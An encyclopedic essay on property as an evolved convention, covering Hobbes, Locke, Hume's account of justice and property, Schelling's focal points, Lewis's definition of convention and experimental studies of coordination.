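# Property as an evolved convention, from Hume to evolutionary game theory

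## What it means to call property a convention

The convention theory of property holds that ownership rests on people leaving one another's possessions alone, each because the others do the same. On this view, the practice can begin without a contract or a government. The Scottish philosopher David Hume set out the theory in 1740, in the third volume of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. In the twentieth century, philosophers, biologists and economists rebuilt it using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two more familiar alternatives are that property is a natural right and that it is a product of the law.

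### Possession and property

Possession is physical control of a thing, whether or not anyone recognises a right to it. A thing is someone's property when others recognise her possession of it and follow a rule of leaving it alone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with a library. Someone who sits at the same table every day may come to feel that it is hers, but if she tells a stranger to move, the other readers are unlikely to take her side. She has possession of the table while she sits there, but it is not her property. A book she has bought is her property, because the other readers accept that nobody else may use it without her permission.

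Lawyers distinguish possession from ownership a little differently. Chambers, in *Ownership and Possession*, notes that a tenant possesses a flat without owning it, and that common-law courts care less about who owns a thing than about which claimant has the better right to possess it. The simpler usage is enough for a theory of how property began. Merrill, in *Ownership and Possession*, describes a world in which people may understand property only as a duty to respect what others already hold. The convention theory is meant to explain this basic respect, to which deeds and land registries were later added.

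The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) observes that the need to avoid conflict establishes only that a society must have some kind of rules about who uses what. The theory therefore does not show that everything ought to have a private owner, and some societies have lasted for millennia without private property in land.

### The accounts Hume faced

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), denied that property could exist without a sovereign, meaning a ruler or assembly strong enough to keep everyone in awe. Where no such power exists, each person has reason to fear attack and so to attack first. A thing then belongs to whoever can get it, for as long as he can keep it. Agreements do not help, because nobody can trust the other side to keep them. In his chapter *Of the Nutrition and Procreation of a Commonwealth*, Hobbes concluded that the sovereign creates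 property by distributing it. He inferred that a subject's title holds against other subjects but not against the sovereign. He also inferred that when a conqueror lets the inhabitants keep their estates, they hold them as the victor's gift, as the English held theirs from William the Conqueror.

John Locke, writing in 1689, argued that property exists before government. In his view, each person owns his body and his labour, so when he works on something unowned, he mixes his labour with it and makes it his, at least where he leaves "enough, and as good" for others. The right comes from natural law, which reason can discover, and would hold even if nobody respected it. Locke emphasized cultivation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on property notes that he doubted whether indigenous hunters or nomadic peoples owned the land they roamed.

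Locke also broke with an older account. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius (1625) and the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf (1672) held that the earth was at first open to everyone, and that private holdings arose when people agreed, openly or tacitly, to divide it and let each keep what he had occupied. Locke objected that if people had needed everyone's consent before they could eat, they would have starved amid plenty. He still gave agreement a role. In a passage that the Fraser Institute's *Property Rights* (2022) quotes, he wrote that men had made unequal possessions practicable "without compact", but only by tacitly agreeing to use money.

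In *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume objected to compacts for a different reason. A promise binds only people who already have the practice of promising, and that practice is itself a convention, so conventions cannot have begun with a promise. According to Pomona College's course notes *Hume on Property* (2018), he agreed with Hobbes that people make property and with Locke that they can have it without a state. He needed to explain how people could arrive at a shared rule without a ruler to impose it or a meeting to adopt it.

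### Payoffs, equilibrium and convention

Game theory can describe concisely how that could happen. A two-player game lists what each player can do and how well each fares under every combination of choices. *Convention for One* (2026), a short philosophical paper, uses the simplest case, in which two drivers approach each other on a road and each must keep to the left or to the right. Neither cares which side, so long as they do not collide. In the payoff table below, the first number in each cell is Driver 1's payoff and the second is Driver 2's.

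| | Driver 2 keeps left | Driver 2 keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Driver 1 keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both drivers keep left. If either one alone switches to the right, his payoff falls from 1 to 0. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, if no player can gain by changing his strategy alone. Both keeping left is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. The other two cells are not, since either driver could raise his payoff from 0 to 1 by switching sides. The table by itself gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over the other. Each driver's choice depends on what he expects the other to do.

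A convention is a regularity that each person follows because he expects others to follow it, where another regularity could have served. The American philosopher David Lewis gave the idea an exact definition in 1969. A convention sustains itself. A driver who knows that everyone else keeps left will do the same without being forced to. A convention could also have been different, as driving on the right in France shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses the possibility of alternatives to separate conventions from other regularities, such as eating, sleeping and breathing.

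Property conventions matter even though they could have been different. *Ideas as Remedies to Inconveniences* (Queloz, 2021) highlights Hume's remark that the rules of justice are artificial but not arbitrary. People need some rule that stops them fighting over things, but which rule they adopt is more open. *A Defense of Humean Property Theory* (Lindsay, 2021) argues that even then, people tend to settle on rules that are simple and come readily to mind, such as letting everyone keep what they already have, or giving the calf to the owner of the cow. Some recent philosophers therefore treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree. Changing a society's conventions would also disrupt the plans people have built on them.

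### Is property like driving?

Two people who want the same field have conflicting interests, unlike two drivers, who want the same outcome. Hobbes's pessimism is persuasive in conflicts like this. The Pomona College notes present his view as a game in which each side can take the other's possessions or leave them alone. The entries rank the outcomes from best (1st) to worst (4th), with your own rank first.

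| | The other takes | The other leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **You take** | 3rd, 3rd | 1st, 4th |
| **You leave** | 4th, 1st | 2nd, 2nd |

You do better by taking, whatever the other person does. If they take too, you get your third-best outcome instead of your worst, and if they leave your things alone, you get your best instead of your second best. The same is true for them, so the only equilibrium is for both to take, although both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each gain by informing on the other. If it describes life without government, mutual restraint cannot last on its own, and Hobbes's sovereign changes the payoffs by punishing those who take.

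As the notes reconstruct it, Hume's reply is that the two lopsided outcomes, in which only one neighbour takes from the other, never last. The neighbour who loses things soon starts taking them too. The real choice is between everyone taking and everyone leaving things alone, and once everyone leaves things alone, nobody has a reason to start taking. As in the driving game, Lindsay says, respect for possessions and a free-for-all are both potentially stable, and what a sensible person does depends on which he expects from others. Unlike in the driving game, the two equilibria differ greatly in value, and respect for possessions is the better one.

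It is doubtful whether Hume was entitled to exclude the lopsided outcomes, as the notes acknowledge. Hume compared property to two men rowing a boat, but a man who stops rowing stops moving, whereas a man who takes his neighbour's grain has the grain. The argument works only if taking provokes a response quick and severe enough to cancel the gain. That is plausible among a few neighbours who meet every day, but much less so in a city of a million, where a thief knows that one more theft will not make the rules collapse. Later theorists replaced the table with others, above all the Hawk-Dove game from biology, in which fighting over a thing is harmful enough that yielding can be the better choice.

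### Starting, lasting and binding

Arguments about property often conflate three questions: how a convention of respecting possession starts, why it lasts, and whether it binds the people who live under it. Answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

In September 1967 the Swedish government moved traffic from the left side of the road to the right. An order started that convention, but Swedish drivers keep to the right today mainly because oncoming drivers do. Property may have begun without any order. In Lindsay's version of Hume's story, neighbours first avoid each other's possessions merely to stay out of fights. They come to expect peaceable behaviour, sometimes leave things unguarded, and find that nothing goes missing. Others copy them. The first holdings need not have been fair, because the convention turns possession into property even if people got what they had by luck,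 fraud or violence. Lindsay considers this an advantage of the theory, though a follower of Locke would find it scandalous.

A convention that started in this way lasts only while people expect one another to follow it. Lindsay calls property both robust and fragile because people who have the habit of respecting possessions often keep it up without outside enforcement, but the convention can break down quickly if they stop expecting restraint from one another. The same may happen if compliance no longer benefits a large enough part of the population. How quickly the convention breaks down depends on why people comply. Someone who respects property purely from long-run self-interest will stop when his interest changes, but someone moved by what economists call strong reciprocity, a readiness to return good treatment even at a personal loss, may go on respecting the property of those who respect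 his.

A convention can bind people in the sense that complying is in their interest, or in the sense that they are morally obliged to comply. Hume distinguished the two, calling interest the "natural obligation" to justice and the sentiment of right and wrong the "moral obligation". He thought that people first established the rules out of interest, and came to approve of them morally later, when they saw the harm that theft did to others and sympathised with the victims.

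Interest and obligation usually coincide, so they are easy to confuse, but a person can have one without the other. A pickpocket who is certain to escape has no interest in leaving a stranger's wallet alone, though nearly everyone would say he has an obligation to. A shopkeeper who pays off a protection racket has an interest in paying but no obligation to. Philosophers disagree about how closely conventions tie the two together. Lewis argued that a convention tends to become a norm, because a person who breaks it acts against his own preferences and other people's, and they will reproach or distrust him for it. The British philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on convention reports, that rational people could keep up a convention of Lewis's kind without ever thinking they ought to follow it. If Gilbert is right, a proof that respecting possessions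 is an equilibrium does not establish that anyone ought to respect them.

Suppose a newcomer had no part in forming the convention and is far stronger than all the people who keep it. It can take what it likes, and the owners cannot recover their possessions or punish it. Hobbes thought that no single human being was in this position, since even the weakest man can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Colonial powers have sometimes come close to it, and writers on artificial intelligence have long asked whether machines might. Does such a newcomer have any interest in leaving the owners' possessions alone? If not, is it still morally obliged to, given that the obligation arose from restraint among people who could hurt each other?

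## Hume's theory of property, 1739–1751

Whether a convention binds someone much stronger than the people who keep it depends on its purpose and on their reasons for keeping it. Hume discussed both in the *Treatise* and again in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), a shorter book for a wider public. *Hume's Conventionalist Account of Property and the History of English Land Law* (Jensen, 2022) starts from the definition of property in Book II of the *Treatise*, published in 1739. Hume defined property as a relation between a person and a thing that permits him to use it and makes it unjust for anyone else to do so. This definition depends on the idea of justice, which Hume explained in Book III a year later. He used the word narrowly, to mean little more than honesty about other people's possessions.

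### Why possessions need a rule

Hume began with the weakness of human beings compared with other animals. A lion needs a lot of food but has the strength and speed to catch it, and a sheep is defenceless but can live on grass. Human beings have large needs and few natural abilities to meet them. They can overcome this weakness only by living together, which lets them combine their strength, specialise and help one another through bad luck. They first learn the benefits of living together in families, which sexual attraction and love of children hold together before anyone has thought about those benefits.

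Larger societies are harder to form because people's generosity is limited. Hume thought that other philosophers had exaggerated human selfishness. He wrote that few people love anyone else more than themselves, but that most people's kind feelings together outweigh their selfish ones, and that heads of families usually spend most of their money on their wives and children. This generosity towards family divides people almost as much as greed does, because a man who wants nothing for himself may still rob his neighbour to feed his children.

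Hume distinguished three kinds of goods: those of the mind, those of the body, and external possessions. Nobody can take away another person's peace of mind. An attacker can destroy someone's health or beauty but gains neither by doing so. External possessions are different because a thief can wear a stolen coat as well as its owner could, and there are never enough possessions for everyone. The convention is meant to make possessions, as far as possible, as secure as the goods of mind and body.

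Ordinary moral feeling does not solve the problem, because it has the same bias. People blame a father, for example, who puts strangers before his own children. Goodwill towards strangers is too weak to restrain greed. Hume concluded that only greed itself can do so, once people notice that they end up with more by leaving one another's things alone. He thought society could originate whether human nature was good or wicked, since people need only be sensible enough to see their own interest.

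### A convention without a promise

Such people develop what Hume calls a "general sense of common interest". Each neighbour sees that mutual restraint would benefit him, and lets the other know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* describes what they express as a conditional intention to hold back so long as the other does. Neither neighbour promises anything.

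Hume's two rowers need no promise either, since each rows because the other does. He thought languages and the use of gold and silver as money develop in the same way.

Unlike a rower who stops rowing, a thief has something to gain, so restraint needs a further explanation. Hume found one in experience. He wrote that the rule "arises gradually" as people break it and suffer for it. From each quarrel they learn what they lose by taking from others. They also learn that their neighbours have drawn the same lesson, which makes it safer to rely on them. In a small group, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the others also notice who broke the rule and stop cooperating with him. An outcast may lose far more than he could steal, so the comparison with the rowers partly holds in such a group. This penalty works only where people can recognise the thief and he cannot do without them.

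Hume held that before the convention existed, nobody could have understood the words "property", "right" and "obligation". In *The Practical Origins of Ideas*, Queloz (2021) contrasts Locke, who looked for a natural relation that makes a thing someone's own, with Hume, who looked for the practical problem that led people to form the idea of property. Hume meant that before the convention there was no property to violate, not that robbery had once been permissible. He also doubted that such a time had ever existed, since every parent has to make some rule about possessions to keep the peace among children.

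Hume was more certain that property is older than the state. In a passage that Jensen quotes, he pointed to American peoples who lived peaceably without a government and followed a captain only in war. Jensen leaves open whether Hume was right about them, and tests the theory on English land rights, which lawyers have long traced to grants from the Crown. Jensen argues that villagers' customary arrangements were older than the feudal settlement that followed the Norman conquest, and operated largely outside it. This is evidence against Hobbes's claim that the English held their estates as William the Conqueror's gift. It is weaker evidence that property can exist without any authority, because England had kings and courts before 1066.

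Hume did not expect the convention to last on its own in a large society. Liberty Matters' *Hume a Hayekian?* (2018) cites his example of draining a meadow. Two neighbours can agree to do it because each knows the project will fail if he shirks, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. Hume thought governments could remedy this, since magistrates have an immediate interest in what benefits their subjects.

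### Single acts and the whole scheme

Hume argued that a single just act can do harm. He imagined a good man who returns a fortune to a miser or a "seditious bigot", which leaves the public worse off. A man may also impoverish himself through such honesty. Returning the fortune is still just, because the benefit comes from everyone following the rule. If people returned property only to owners who deserved it, nobody's possessions would be safe from neighbours who thought badly of him.

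In *Some farther Considerations with regard to Justice*, an appendix to the *Enquiry*, Hume compared the good that comes from kindness to a wall and the good that comes from justice to a vault. Every stone added to a wall makes it higher, and every kind act does some good by itself. A stone in a vault would fall without the others to hold it up, and the good of a just act likewise depends on other people acting justly.

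In the *Treatise*, Hume claimed that every individual benefits from justice on balance, because society would dissolve without it. He was comparing the whole scheme of justice with having no scheme, but a thief does not choose between those two.

Commentators also disagree about whose benefit gives the rules their authority. Jensen reads Hume as holding that people have a duty to obey the rules only when everyone can reasonably expect to benefit. Chwaszcza (2013), in *Hume and the Social Contract*, reads him as a rule-consequentialist, who judges a rule by the consequences of society having it. If Jensen is right, a group that would be better off without the rules seems to have no duty to obey them. On Chwaszcza's reading, it might still have a duty, because society needs the rules.

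### From interest to approval

In a tribe or nation, people easily lose sight of their own interest in keeping the rule. They still notice other people's thefts, and even those that do not affect them displease them. Hume explained this by sympathy, his term for the way people catch feelings from others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a visitor who sees instruments laid out for someone else's surgery. He forms an idea of the patient's fear, and because the patient is a person like himself, the idea becomes lively enough to turn into fear. In the same way, an onlooker shares the distress that a theft causes, and this unease makes him disapprove of the theft. He then applies the same standard to his own conduct, partly because he also shares other people's feelings about him.

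Upbringing and reputation strengthen the feeling. Politicians praise honesty because it makes people easier to govern. Hume denied that they could have invented morality, since the word "honourable" would mean nothing to people who had never felt approval. Parents train their children in honesty early because they see that an honest man is more useful to himself and to others. Once everybody thinks well of people who respect property, anyone who wants to live on good terms with his neighbours has to make respecting it a fixed rule.

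Hume admitted that sympathy with the public interest is "too weak to controul our passions", though strong enough to shape people's judgements. It is therefore hard to say what moves an honest person when honesty is against their interest, a difficulty the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Hume thought that the motive behind an act makes it virtuous. That motive cannot originally be the wish to act virtuously, or the explanation would be circular. Yet a borrower who repays a debauched lender seems to act only from a wish to be honest. Some commentators suggest that the real motive is redirected greed, others that it is a settled policy of following the rules, and others that Hume exempted justice from his general principle and accepted a sense of duty as the motive. The choice matters because greed gives a person no reason to be honest once theft is profitable, while a sense of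 duty still can.

### The sensible knave

Hume addressed profitable theft in the conclusion of the *Enquiry*. A "sensible knave" agrees that society could not survive without property and that honesty is usually the best policy. He generally keeps the rule but breaks it whenever he can profit without doing noticeable damage. Hume conceded that it would be a little difficult to find an answer that convinces a man who thinks this reasoning needs one.

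Hume nevertheless replied that decent people feel a disgust at treachery that no profit can outweigh, and that they could not be happy without a clear conscience. He added that knaves tend to overreach. They mean to cheat in moderation, but they meet a temptation too large to resist and lose everyone's trust for good. Even a knave who is never caught has given up his self-respect for "worthless toys and gewgaws", when conversation, study and the beauties of nature cost nothing.

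Hume's warning about overreaching concerns risk, so it has little force against a knave who is very careful, or so powerful that exposure would not hurt him. Hume's other replies appeal to feelings that the knave may not have. Hume recognized this, writing that a man whose heart does not rebel at such maxims has lost "a considerable motive to virtue" and can be expected to behave accordingly. Hume could explain why most people are honest, but he had no argument that would give the knave a reason to be honest.

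### When justice lapses

Hume imagined conditions in which justice would be useless, to show that it depends on its usefulness. In the *Treatise* he described two. Either nature supplies everything anyone could want, as in the poets' golden age, or everyone cares about others as much as about himself. Real life comes close to both at times. Nobody owns the air, and Hume observed in *Of Justice*, a section of the *Enquiry*, that where land is plentiful and water scarce, people may own water but not land. Husbands and wives largely stop distinguishing each other's possessions. He added that religious enthusiasts had often tried to hold all goods in common, but resumed separate property when their selfishness returned.

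The *Enquiry* also covers the opposite extremes. After a shipwreck, survivors seize whatever might save them, regardless of who owns it. Hume asked whether anyone would think it criminal to divide bread equally by force in a famine. A virtuous man who falls among ruffians picks up the nearest sword or shield without asking whose it is, and nations at war suspend justice towards each other. Hume concluded that making justice totally useless would "suspend its obligation upon mankind". He applied the same reasoning to rational creatures too weak to resist us, in a passage that philosophers still dispute.

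Some of these cases are more convincing than others. Two selfless people who both need the only boat at noon still have to settle who takes it, so universal kindness would end theft without removing every use for rules. The cases also differ in who finds justice useless. In a famine the whole society does, whereas among ruffians it is the good man, whose restraint protects neither himself nor anyone else. Neither case covers a person who could safely ignore the rules while everybody else still needed them.

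### Did anyone design it?

Many readers see Hume as an early theorist of spontaneous order, the idea that useful institutions can grow out of many people's separate actions without anyone planning them. The economist Friedrich Hayek, who made the idea famous, described Hume's doctrine in 1963 as "the theory of the growth of an order" (quoted in O'Driscoll 2015). Jensen links Hume to his contemporary Adam Ferguson's remark that institutions result from human action but not from human design. Hume's comparisons with language and money support this reading. Even where he imagined people working out the rules of property all at once, he wrote that such thoughts in fact "arise insensibly and by degrees".

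Salter (2015), in *Hume without Spontaneous Order*, calls the reading unconvincing and anachronistic. He argues that Hume took over the natural lawyers' account of property as a convention, elaborated it, and then separately explained the obligation to respect property. Hume's own writing gives this some support. In a note to the *Enquiry*, he described his theory of the origin of property as "in the main, the same" as the one Grotius had hinted at and adopted. He opened the chapter on property in the *Treatise* by asking how people established the rules and why they think it virtuous to keep them, and he insisted that these were distinct questions. AdamSmithWorks' *Nature, Convention, & Natural Convention* quotes the scholar Stephen Buckle, who similarly held that Hume wanted to complete natural law, not replace it.

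An exchange on the website Liberty Matters suggests a middle position. Nicholas Capaldi argued there that Hume had anticipated Hayek. The reply, *Hume a Hayekian?*, speaks instead of the unintended consequences of intentional actions: people act for reasons, see what happens, and either correct their course or leave things alone. This fits the *Treatise* better, because Hume wrote that every member of society is aware of the common interest and tells the others that he will keep the rule if they do. The people he describes know what the rule is for, even if none of them foresees the body of law that will grow out of it. "Spontaneous" is a fair word for a rule that no authority imposed, but it is misleading if it suggests that nobody understood what they were doing.

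### Who gets what

An agreement to respect possessions does not settle who gets what. In *Of the rules, which determine property*, Hume rejected giving each thing to the person it suits best, because a thing may suit several people and each will judge in his own favour. In the *Enquiry* he recalled the young Cyrus of Persia, who awarded a long coat to a tall boy and a short coat to a small one. Cyrus's tutor taught him that peace depends on general rules. Hume listed five such rules and gave two kinds of reason for most of them.

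| Rule | Who owns the thing | Reason from usefulness | Reason from the imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present possession | Whoever holds it when the society forms | People are most reluctant to part with what they are used to, so they readily agree | Possession already resembles property |
| Occupation | The first to possess it | It leaves no interval in which people might fight | First possession attracts the most attention |
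| Prescription | Whoever has held it for a very long time | Old titles become too obscure to settle | Distant events seem less real |
| Accession | The owner of something larger that it goes with, as fruit goes with a garden | None | People think of the two things together |
| Succession | The dead owner's children or near relations | People work harder if their families will inherit | Thinking of the parent brings the child to mind |

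Present possession is useful only for getting a society started, because afterwards it would let every robber keep what he stole. The other rules leave room for argument. A boar in a trap belongs to the trapper if it cannot escape, but Hume doubted anyone could say exactly how unlikely an escape has to be. A hunter who has run a hare to exhaustion has a grievance if someone else grabs it, while a man reaching for a wild apple has none if another is quicker. Someone who lands on a small desert island owns all of it at once, but if the island is the size of Great Britain, he owns only the part he occupies.

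Hume thought Locke's theory did not help with such cases, because a herdsman can acquire a meadow merely by grazing his cattle on it, and "joining" one's labour to a thing is only a figure of speech. Labour alters the thing, and the alteration connects it with the worker in people's minds. Hume thought connections like this explain most of the rules. People who already link two things in thought like to add further links, just as they put similar books together on a shelf. When they have to assign a thing to someone, they choose the person they already connect with it.

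Hume gave the example of a German, a Frenchman and a Spaniard who quarrel over three bottles of wine: a Rhenish, a Burgundy and a port. An umpire who wanted to look impartial would give each man the wine of his own country. (Hume treated port as Spanish, though it comes from Portugal.) The German may prefer the Burgundy, but all three could have guessed this division, much like what the economist Thomas Schelling later called a focal point.

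In a footnote, Hume wrote that he suspected the rules of property were fixed more by the imagination than by public interest, though he left readers to choose. He illustrated the imagination's power and limits with an old puzzle. Two groups of Greek colonists heard that a nearby city was deserted, and each sent a messenger to find out. The messengers saw that the report was true and raced to claim the city. The slower one, seeing he would lose, threw his spear and fixed it in the gates before his rival arrived. Hume thought the dispute impossible to decide, because reaching the gates and piercing them with a spear both create a connection with the city, and people have no exact standard for comparing the two. The runners' actions counted only because the colonies had sent them, and they ran for the gates because a gate readily stands for a whole city. Schlicht (1995), in *Hume's Counterpoint*,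 adds that if one runner had been an ordinary colonist instead of a messenger, Hume would probably have awarded the city to the other side.

Schlicht compares the chapter to musical counterpoint, with usefulness and imagination as two separate arguments. In the edition he used, the discussion of succession has 14 lines of text and 182 lines of footnotes about the imagination. In his view, the two arguments depend on each other. Usefulness alone cannot explain why people keep simple rules, because one could improve almost any rule by adding an exception for cases where breaking it does more good. People must also prefer rules that are clear. Occupation, for example, has the advantage that everyone can see who came first, but it is not obviously efficient. It encourages wasteful races, and the winner may leave the thing idle while someone else has an immediate use for it.

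The rules can also conflict. Schlicht's example is the Falkland Islands, over which Britain and Argentina fought a war. He assigns them to Britain by occupation and to Argentina by accession, because they are small islands near a large country. The rules are not universal either. Some hunter-gatherers have no private property in land, many peoples divide a dead person's goods among the clan, and others burn the goods or bury them with the body. Schlicht suggests that even burning the goods may serve clarity, by removing things whose ownership would be uncertain. He may be right, but a theory that can explain both inheriting goods and destroying them is hard to test.

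Hume's emphasis changed in 1751. In the main text of the *Enquiry*, he wrote that the good of mankind was the only object of the laws of property, and he justified inheritance and ownership of what one produces as encouragements to work. But in a note to the appendix, he kept his older view and distinguished the need for stable possession, which is "obvious, strong, and invincible", from the choice of who gets what, which may rest on much slighter grounds, including turns of the imagination. Slight grounds can still prevent a fight, because two people who would never agree about which of them could make better use of a field may agree at once about who was there first.

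## Focal points and the first formal theory of convention, 1960–1969

Hume thought that people often settle who owns a thing by giving it to whoever they already associate with it. He did not fully explain why the loser should accept a decision based on such a slight connection. In 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling proposed that the loser accepts it because he expects the winner to expect him to. Lewis built on Schelling's work when he defined convention in 1969.

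### Meeting without talking

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) imagined a man who loses his wife in a department store when they have not agreed where to meet. She will go wherever she predicts he will go, so he needs a place so obvious that each can be sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling called such a place a focal point, meaning an option that people converge on without communicating because each expects it to stand out to the others.

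He tried puzzles of this kind on a few dozen people, a sample he admitted was unscientific. In one puzzle, two partners win a prize if both name heads or both name tails. Heads was chosen by 36 people and tails by 6, so two of them picked at random would match about three times in four. Another puzzle was to meet someone in New York City without knowing where or when. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

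The answers depend on what the players have in common. Many of Schelling's respondents were students in New Haven, Connecticut. He told the Richmond Fed's magazine Region Focus (2005) that in the 1950s students at men's colleges in New England often met their dates in New York, where their trains arrived at Grand Central. Later students almost never chose Grand Central. A focal point also has to be unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the 11 people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads all went to different ones.

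Schelling wrote that finding a focal point may depend on "imagination more than on logic". Hume's umpire, who gives the German the Rhenish wine, also relies on imagination. Hume thought it influenced people because they enjoy adding one connection to another. Schelling's players need not enjoy the connection or think it fair, and would follow a sign on the wall just as readily if they expected their partners to follow it. Schelling's account explains how a connection can settle a dispute between people who both know it is trivial. It also implies that the connection may fail with a stranger who does not notice it.

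### When interests conflict

Schelling also gave his players conflicting interests, like those of an owner and an intruder, and still did not let them communicate. He called this tacit bargaining. In one version of heads or tails, A gets $3 and B gets $2 if both choose heads, the prizes are reversed if both choose tails, and neither gets anything if they differ. Sixteen of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's chose heads. Most B's thus settled for the smaller prize, whereas if all the players had held out for $3, they would have won nothing.

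In the puzzle closest to property, one player gets a sheet of paper marked with an X and the other gets a blank sheet. The player with the X may erase it, and the player with the blank sheet may write one. If exactly one sheet ends up with an X, its holder gets $3 and the other player gets $2. Otherwise they get nothing. Of the 22 players who started with the X, 18 kept it, and 14 of the 19 who started with a blank sheet left it blank. Schelling attributed this to the status quo being more obvious than a change. A player with a blank sheet could win the $3 only if his partner gave up the X at the same time, and he had no reason to expect that.

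Features of a landscape can work in the same way. Schelling described two commanders who each want as much territory as possible without a battle and must choose where to stop without consulting each other. On a map with a river and several roads, 14 of 22 players on one side and 14 of 23 on the other chose the river. Among those who avoided the river, he found one match in 56 possible pairs.

Extra information can weaken a focal point. When two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a $25 tax, most divided it in proportion, $10 and $15. After Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most chose equal shares.

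He believed focal points also influence open negotiations. A negotiator who gives ground needs an obvious place to stop, or the other side will expect him to keep retreating. Troops who retreat to a river can credibly make a stand there, but if they give up the river, they may have no other obvious line to hold. A landowner has a similar reason to defend a boundary hedge. If he lets his neighbour take one yard beyond it, he will find it harder to explain why he refuses the next.

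Schelling's figures show that people can coordinate despite a conflict of interest, but suggest that conflict makes it harder. Two players paired at random would match about 75% of the time in the original game of heads or tails, but only about 58% of the time in the version with unequal prizes.

### Lewis's definition

In *Convention*, Lewis (1969) wanted to answer the philosopher W. V. Quine's objection that people could not have created language by agreement, since they would have needed a language to agree in. Hume had raised a similar objection to founding property on promises. Lewis took the idea of a coordination problem from Schelling and arrived at a theory "along the lines of Hume's". He quoted Hume's account of the common sense of interest in full.

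Lewis's central concept was the coordination equilibrium, a stricter kind of Nash equilibrium in which no player would have done better if any one player alone, himself included, had acted differently. Two drivers who both keep left are in a coordination equilibrium, because neither would be better off if either one switched sides. Mutual theft between neighbours in a prisoner's dilemma is a Nash equilibrium but not a coordination equilibrium, because each would gain if the other stopped stealing.

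Lewis's full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, applies to a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a situation that keeps recurring. The regularity is a convention if it meets five conditions, and if it is common knowledge that it does:

1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform to it.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
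4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Some other regularity, which nobody could follow at the same time, would meet the fourth condition if people followed it instead.

Lewis takes an example from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where local telephone calls used to cut off after three minutes. Residents developed a convention that the original caller would ring back while the other person waited. They did this and expected it of each other, which satisfies the first two conditions. The third holds because both people cared much more about resuming the conversation than about who dialled. The fourth holds because a caller who rings back also wants the other person to wait, since the line will be engaged if both ring. The fifth holds because the person who received the call could have rung back instead.

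Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Without this condition, a resident might know the rule but hesitate to ring back because she doubts that her friend knows it. Lewis thought people rarely had expectations about one another's expectations beyond about the fourth level, and that they usually got the simpler ones directly from experience.

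Lewis explained how conventions last by appealing to precedent, which he treated as a kind of focal point. A solution stands out because people reached it last time, even if by luck, and each success gives them more reason to expect the next. But precedents can be ambiguous. Suppose Ann rang Bob yesterday and rang back when the line failed, but today Bob rang Ann and the line failed again. Following precedent could mean that Ann rings back or that the original caller does. People need several precedents, or a shared sense of which similarities matter, before they can know what rule they are following.

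The philosopher Tyler Burge objected in 1975 that people can follow a convention without knowing that it has an alternative. His example was an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. He argued that its language is still conventional because its people could have learned another with similar effort. The objection also applies to property. Many people have believed that God or nature set their rules of ownership, and on Lewis's definition they would have no convention of property, even if those rules were arbitrary.

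Lewis used grazing land as an example. He supposed that everyone wants a portion for his exclusive use, that it matters little who gets which portion, and that nobody thinks it worthwhile to take someone else's. Any division that people respect is then a convention. This seemed to him to be Hume's theory of property, but he did not define property this way himself, because the law may let another claimant evict a squatter whom the neighbours leave alone.

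Lewis's example leaves out the hardest part of Hume's problem, which is to explain why people stop taking one another's possessions. Lewis assumed that they already see no profit in doing so. If two people want the same field and each wants the other to give way, their interests differ too much to meet Lewis's conditions. The British economist Robert Sugden later argued for a broader definition of convention that covers property.

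### Testing focal points in the laboratory

In *Focal points in pure coordination games*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) tested whether people use rules like Hume's to coordinate. They showed participants diagrams of circles and squares, and each participant had to assign the circles to the squares in the same way as an unseen partner. Participants tended to follow a rule of closeness, which assigns each circle to the nearest square, and a rule of accession, which keeps a cluster of circles together. Hume's rule of accession similarly assigns a garden's fruit to the garden's owner.

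These participants had no conflict of interest, but those in an earlier experiment by the same team did. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) describes the earlier experiment, in which pairs bargained over £10. Each player received four cards at random from a set of four aces and four twos. The four aces were worth £10 together and nothing separately, so the players usually had to pool their cards. Each then demanded a sum, and they reached agreement if their demands totalled no more than £10. When both held two aces, 95% demanded £5. When one held three aces and the other held one, about half of each group still demanded £5, but a third of those with one ace asked for only £2.50. Holding fewer aces made some players ask for less, even though the cards were dealt at random and the aces were worthless unless combined.

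Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich found in 2008 that even a tiny conflict of interest could sharply reduce coordination. Their players chose between options labelled X and Y. When a match on either label paid both players $5, 76% chose X, so two random players would match 64% of the time. When a match instead paid one player $5.10 and the other $5, with X favouring one and Y the other, the expected rate of matches fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from coin tosses. The rate was 46% when the larger payment was $6 and 47% when it was $10.

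When the payments differed by only ten cents, the players whom X favoured chose it less often than their partners did. Some players may have given way because they expected a greedy partner, while the partner gave way too. When the difference was larger, most players chose the option that paid them more, which also led to mismatches. Small prizes do not seem to explain these mismatches. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) repeated the experiment with smaller and larger prizes, and larger prizes improved coordination only when the payments were equal.

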